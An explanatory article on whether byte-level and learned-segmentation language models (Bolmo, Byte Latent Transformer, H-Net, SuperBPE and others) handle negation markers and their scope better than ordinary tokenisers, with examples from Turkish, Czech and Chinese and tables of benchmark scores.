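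Longer sequences make each use of the model more expensive and reduce how much text it can process at once. In Şakar's test, 512 tokens covered about 1,950 characters with Morpheus and 2,546 with byte-level BPE. A developer would accept these drawbacks only for a clear improvement, and the evidence of improvement comes from models of up to about a billion parameters.

These obstacles are smaller for a model that focuses on one language. When Asgari and colleagues built MorphBPE, Arabic already had a fast segmentation program and large collections of words split into morphemes. They could use MorphBPE in Fanar because they work at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, which develops that model.

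## Would bytes or learned cuts remove the problem?

A model that reads bytes never receives a token like "gelm", so tokenisation can't obscure a negative suffix. But it also has no ready-made token for "not". It has to assemble every word from its bytes, and it has several times as many symbols to process. Newer designs reduce the work by grouping bytes inside the model, which again requires choosing where to cut the text.

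### What a byte-level model reads

A byte-level model has a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes and a few special symbols. The model reads *gelmedi*, "did not come", as seven bytes and writes text one byte at a time.

UTF-8 gives a single byte only to the 128 characters of ASCII, an American standard from the 1960s that covers the unaccented Latin alphabet. Most accented European letters take two bytes, as do Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic letters. The main scripts of India and most Chinese characters take three bytes per character. The word or affix for "not" therefore varies in length:

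| Language | "Not" | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | -me- | 2 | 2 |
| Czech | ne- | 2 | 2 |
| English | not | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese | 不 | 1 | 3 |
| Russian | не | 2 | 4 |
| Hebrew | לא | 2 | 4 |
| Vietnamese | không | 5 | 6 |
| Hindi | नहीं | 4 | 12 |

The gap between English and Hindi is smaller over whole texts. In *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?*, Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026) report that the same content takes 1.04 times as many bytes in Turkish as in English, 1.4 times as many in Hebrew, 1.8 in Russian, 2.4 in Hindi and 2.9 in Malayalam.

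Byte sequences are much longer than token sequences in every language. Qwen3.8's tokens average 4.35 bytes in English and 3.84 in Chinese, so a byte-level version would process about four times as many symbols in those languages. A transformer runs each symbol through all its layers, so computation grows at least in proportion to the sequence length.

### Plain bytes in a large model

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted Qwen3.8-27B to ungrouped bytes. The model's vocabulary already included all 256 bytes, so they deleted the longer tokens, left the other weights as they were and continued training for about a week on eight GPUs.

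The converted model predicted English text as well as the original within 100 training steps, but Chinese took nearly the whole week. After the first of two training stages, the model could not translate any of 12 technical terms from English into Chinese, although it could explain 11 of them in Chinese when asked in English. It still had the knowledge but had lost the connection between each concept and the bytes of the Chinese word. After further training, it could translate all 12.

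These are some of the final scores, in percent, without step-by-step reasoning. CUTE and EXECUTE test whether a model can spell words and insert, delete or swap characters.

| Test | Original | Byte version |
|---|---|---|
| CUTE (English) | 75.2 | 84.0 |
| EXECUTE (Chinese part) | 81.6 | 93.9 |
| Choosing a Chinese homophone | 96.5 | 57.5 |
| Chinese exam questions | 88.1 | 83.4 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 92.8 | 93.6 |

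Noticing single letters matters for negation because Czech *přišel*, "he came", differs from *nepřišel*, "he did not come", by only two letters. But the advantage on CUTE shrank to under two points when both versions could reason before answering. The change to bytes also lowered performance on homophones. A tokenised model can attach facts to the token for a character, and some of those facts were lost in the change.

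The byte version also generates Chinese text at about a quarter of the original's speed, because it takes as long to generate each byte as the original takes for each token.

### The *Nature* study

*Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes* describes another way to convert existing models. Researchers from LMU Munich, the Allen Institute for AI and three other institutions published it in *Nature*, and LMU announced it in an October press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The method needs less than 1% of the training that a byte-level model usually takes.

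The same researchers had described the method in a preprint. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, started from Olmo 3 7B, an open model with an ordinary tokeniser. Their converted model, Bolmo, works as follows:

1. A small network reads the bytes and gives each one a vector that reflects the bytes before it.
2. A boundary predictor divides the bytes into groups called patches.
3. The large transformer from Olmo 3 processes one vector per patch, much as it used to process one per token.
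4. A second small network turns the results back into bytes. For each byte it writes, it also predicts whether the patch ends there.

The researchers first froze the large transformer and trained the new parts to imitate the original model, using text equal to 9.8 billion tokens. They then trained everything together on 39.3 billion.

Bolmo's boundary predictor learns from the old tokeniser's cuts and soon matches more than 99% of them. If the old tokeniser split *gelmedi* into "gelm" and "edi", Bolmo would probably group the bytes in the same way. However, Bolmo has no fixed vocabulary, and its small networks have access to the letters inside each patch.

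To separate the effect of bytes from that of extra training, Minixhofer and colleagues also continued training the original Olmo 3 on the same data:

| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3, extra training | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE (English) | 56.9 | 72.9 | 78.6 |
| EXECUTE (several languages) | 55.1 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Code | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |

Most of the improvement on character tasks came from the training data, which included exercises modelled on CUTE. Bolmo gained 21.7 points on CUTE, while the model that kept its tokeniser gained 16. On EXECUTE, extra training added 14.1 points and reading bytes added another 2.4.

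Of the preprint's tests, only EXECUTE covers human languages other than English. The exercises were all in English, so the gain on EXECUTE suggests that some of the skill carries over to other languages. The preprint gives only a single average for EXECUTE, so it is unclear which languages those are.

Grouping solves most of the speed problem. Bolmo writes about 125 bytes per second, compared with 150 for the original model.

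### Cuts that depend on the text

Instead of copying a tokeniser, a model can choose its cuts from the text itself. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, cut where the next byte is hard to predict. The measure is entropy, calculated from the probability *p* of each possible next byte:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose a model has the following expectations while reading *gelmedi* (invented figures):

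| Read so far | Possible next letters | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| gel | d 40%, m 40%, i 20% | 1.5 |
| gelm | e 80%, i 20% | 0.7 |
| gelme | d 40%, k 40%, z 20% | 1.5 |

Cutting wherever entropy exceeds 1 bit gives the correct "gel", "me" and "di". Suffixes often begin where several continuations are possible, so this approach looks promising for Turkish. In real words, however, the first letters of a stem can be just as hard to predict, so the same rule may also cut inside stems.

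The model also has to place each cut without access to the next letter. It would therefore split *gelmek*, "to come", into "gel", "me" and "k", breaking the infinitive ending *-mek*. Bolmo's predictor uses the next byte when processing a prompt, so it could in principle cut after "gelme" when a *d* follows but not when a *k* follows.

Pagnoni and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and report that theirs was the first byte-level design to match tokenised models at that scale.

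H-Net, from Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, learns its cuts while it learns to predict text. A small network gives each byte a vector, and the model compares two adjusted versions of neighbouring vectors, **q** for the current byte and **k** for the one before. The probability of a cut between them is:

p = ½ (1 − cos(**q**, **k**))

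The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The model makes a cut when the probability reaches the threshold of 0.5. A cosine of 0.6 gives a probability of 0.2, so the model makes no cut. A cosine of −0.4 gives 0.7, so it cuts.

Yes-or-no cuts are as hard to train in H-Net as in the Turkish tokeniser Morpheus. H-Net therefore blends the vector of an uncertain chunk with that of the chunk before it. If the probability of the cut is 0.6, the result is 60% the new chunk and 40% the previous one. Training can then adjust the probability gradually. A separate penalty steers the average length of the chunks, but nothing in the training rewards a cut at a morpheme boundary.

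An H-Net model with over a billion parameters matched a BPE model trained on the same English text with the same computation. In Chinese, H-Net did better, scoring 66.3% against the BPE model's 59.9% on pronoun questions where guessing gives about 50%. That fits the idea that learned cuts help most where spaces don't mark word boundaries, although it is only one test.

### What do such models learn to treat as units?

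In August 2026, Vemula and Krishnamurthy tested whether learned cuts fall between morphemes. They trained small H-Nets on 18 languages, adjusting the amount of text so that each language had about the same content. They also trained subword segmental language models (SSLMs), which learn to predict text by weighting every possible split of each word by its probability. They scored the cuts with MorphScore.

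The H-Nets' alignment scores (F1) were below 0.1 in every language. The SSLMs' scores ranged from about 0.26 in Telugu to 0.65 in Hindi, and were usually higher than those of BPE and WordPiece. The SSLMs beat every other method in the study in Turkish and Malayalam, but in Hebrew they scored about 0.63, while some ordinary tokenisers had nearly perfect scores.

The good Turkish result doesn't show that SSLMs isolate the negative suffix, because MorphScore normally treats *-me-* and the tense ending as one piece.

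The cuts also changed during training. The English SSLM first split "reaping" into "rea" and "ping", then settled on "reap" and "ing". The Tamil one split *vakuttu* correctly, into "vaku" and "ttu", after 450 steps, but by step 7,150 it had switched to "va", "kutta" and "u". Vemula and Krishnamurthy infer that moving away from the morpheme boundary helped the model predict text. If so, a model that learns its own cuts may stop separating a negation marker cleanly even after learning to do so.

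The H-Nets had about 3 million parameters, compared with 680 million or more in Hwang and colleagues' experiments, so larger ones might divide text differently. Two of the reported measurements also seem to conflict. The H-Nets used five or more tokens per word in some agglutinative languages, yet their tokens averaged 17 to 18.5 characters in scripts other than Latin. Both can be true only if the averages count different things, for example if the second counts each distinct token once.

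Vemula and Krishnamurthy used the SSLMs' cuts to pre-split text for small BERT-type models. In Telugu, perplexity fell from 9.9 to 2.9, averaged over three tokenisers. Shorter tokens may account for some of this fall, as with loss per token. With BPE, the parsing score rose only from 66.3 to 66.8, and tagging stayed at 88.4. Pre-splitting with Morfessor, which doesn't use a language model, raised the parsing score to 69.2.

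### Tokens longer than a word

Other researchers have made tokens longer. Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *SuperBPE*, train a BPE tokeniser in two stages. The first is ordinary BPE, and the second allows merges across spaces, so a frequent phrase such as "by the way" can become one token. In their best version, the first stage supplies 180,000 tokens and the second another 20,000.

In a comparison of 8-billion-parameter English models trained with the same computation, SuperBPE raised the average score on 30 tasks from 39.8 to 43.8 and reduced the computation needed to run the model by 27%. Most of the gain came from the 12 multiple-choice tasks, where scores rose by an average of almost 10 points. In the published scores for the other 18 tasks, the average gain was 0.3 points.

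BoundlessBPE also allows merges across word boundaries. Vemula and Krishnamurthy compared both methods with ordinary BPE in BERT-type models of 12 million parameters. These are the parsing scores:

| Tokeniser | English | Telugu | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 75.6 | 66.3 | 88.2 |
| SuperBPE | 68.3 | 62.7 | 80.9 |
| BoundlessBPE | 61.7 | 57.6 | 78.1 |

The scores may have fallen because a parser must produce a separate output for each word, which is awkward when one token covers two words. Each phrase in a small vocabulary also takes the place of a word or suffix.

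When tokens can cross spaces, English "not" can fuse with its neighbours in tokens such as "is not" and "not a", much as Turkish *-me-* fuses with a stem. This may do little harm, because only frequent phrases get their own tokens, and these appear often in training. Gemma's negation feature, for instance, responded to the fused Chinese token 我不, "I not". Some fusions could even help. A token for "not only" would distinguish it from an ordinary "not", which is useful because "She not only sings but also dances" means that she does sing.

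Scope is harder to represent. In "You must not drive", the negation's scope includes "drive" but not "must". A "must not" token would combine the marker with a word outside its scope, and a "not drive" token would combine it with a word inside its scope. Either token would need two labels, as "gelme" does.

*From Bytes to Ideas* describes a model that uses both short and long units. It reads bytes and groups them into words, then pairs of words, then groups of up to four words. "Not" is therefore a unit at one stage and part of a larger unit at the next.

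### Finding the marker and its scope

None of the results above comes from a test of negation, and the closest evidence is older or indirect. Character-level translation systems missed a deleted German *un-* more often than a BPE system did, and the model with ByT5's tokeniser performed well on Turkish text with spelling errors. Neither result shows how well a modern byte-level model handles negated verbs.

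A byte-level model still has to distinguish letters that mark negation from the same letters in other words. Czech *nevím*, "I don't know", *nebe*, "sky", and *nebo*, "or", all begin with the same two bytes. A tokeniser with whole-word tokens for *nebe* and *nebo* already separates them from negated words. A byte-level model has to do this using the letters that follow, much as Llama 2 rebuilds a split word in its early layers. The five bytes of Turkish *gelme* also don't show whether it means "don't come" or "coming".

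Bytes add no information about scope either. In "You must not drive because it is dangerous", the model has to recognise that "dangerous" is outside the scope of "not". "Dangerous" starts five words after "not", or 24 bytes, so a model that reads plain bytes has to connect symbols over a longer distance. Grouping the bytes shortens that distance again.

The comparison between Bolmo and the further-trained Olmo 3 would be a good template for the missing test, since they share a starting point and training data. Researchers could convert a multilingual model to bytes in the same way and test both versions on Czech and Turkish sentences that differ only in negation, using common and rare verbs. If the byte version detected negation better but answered questions about its scope no better, bytes would help only with finding the marker.
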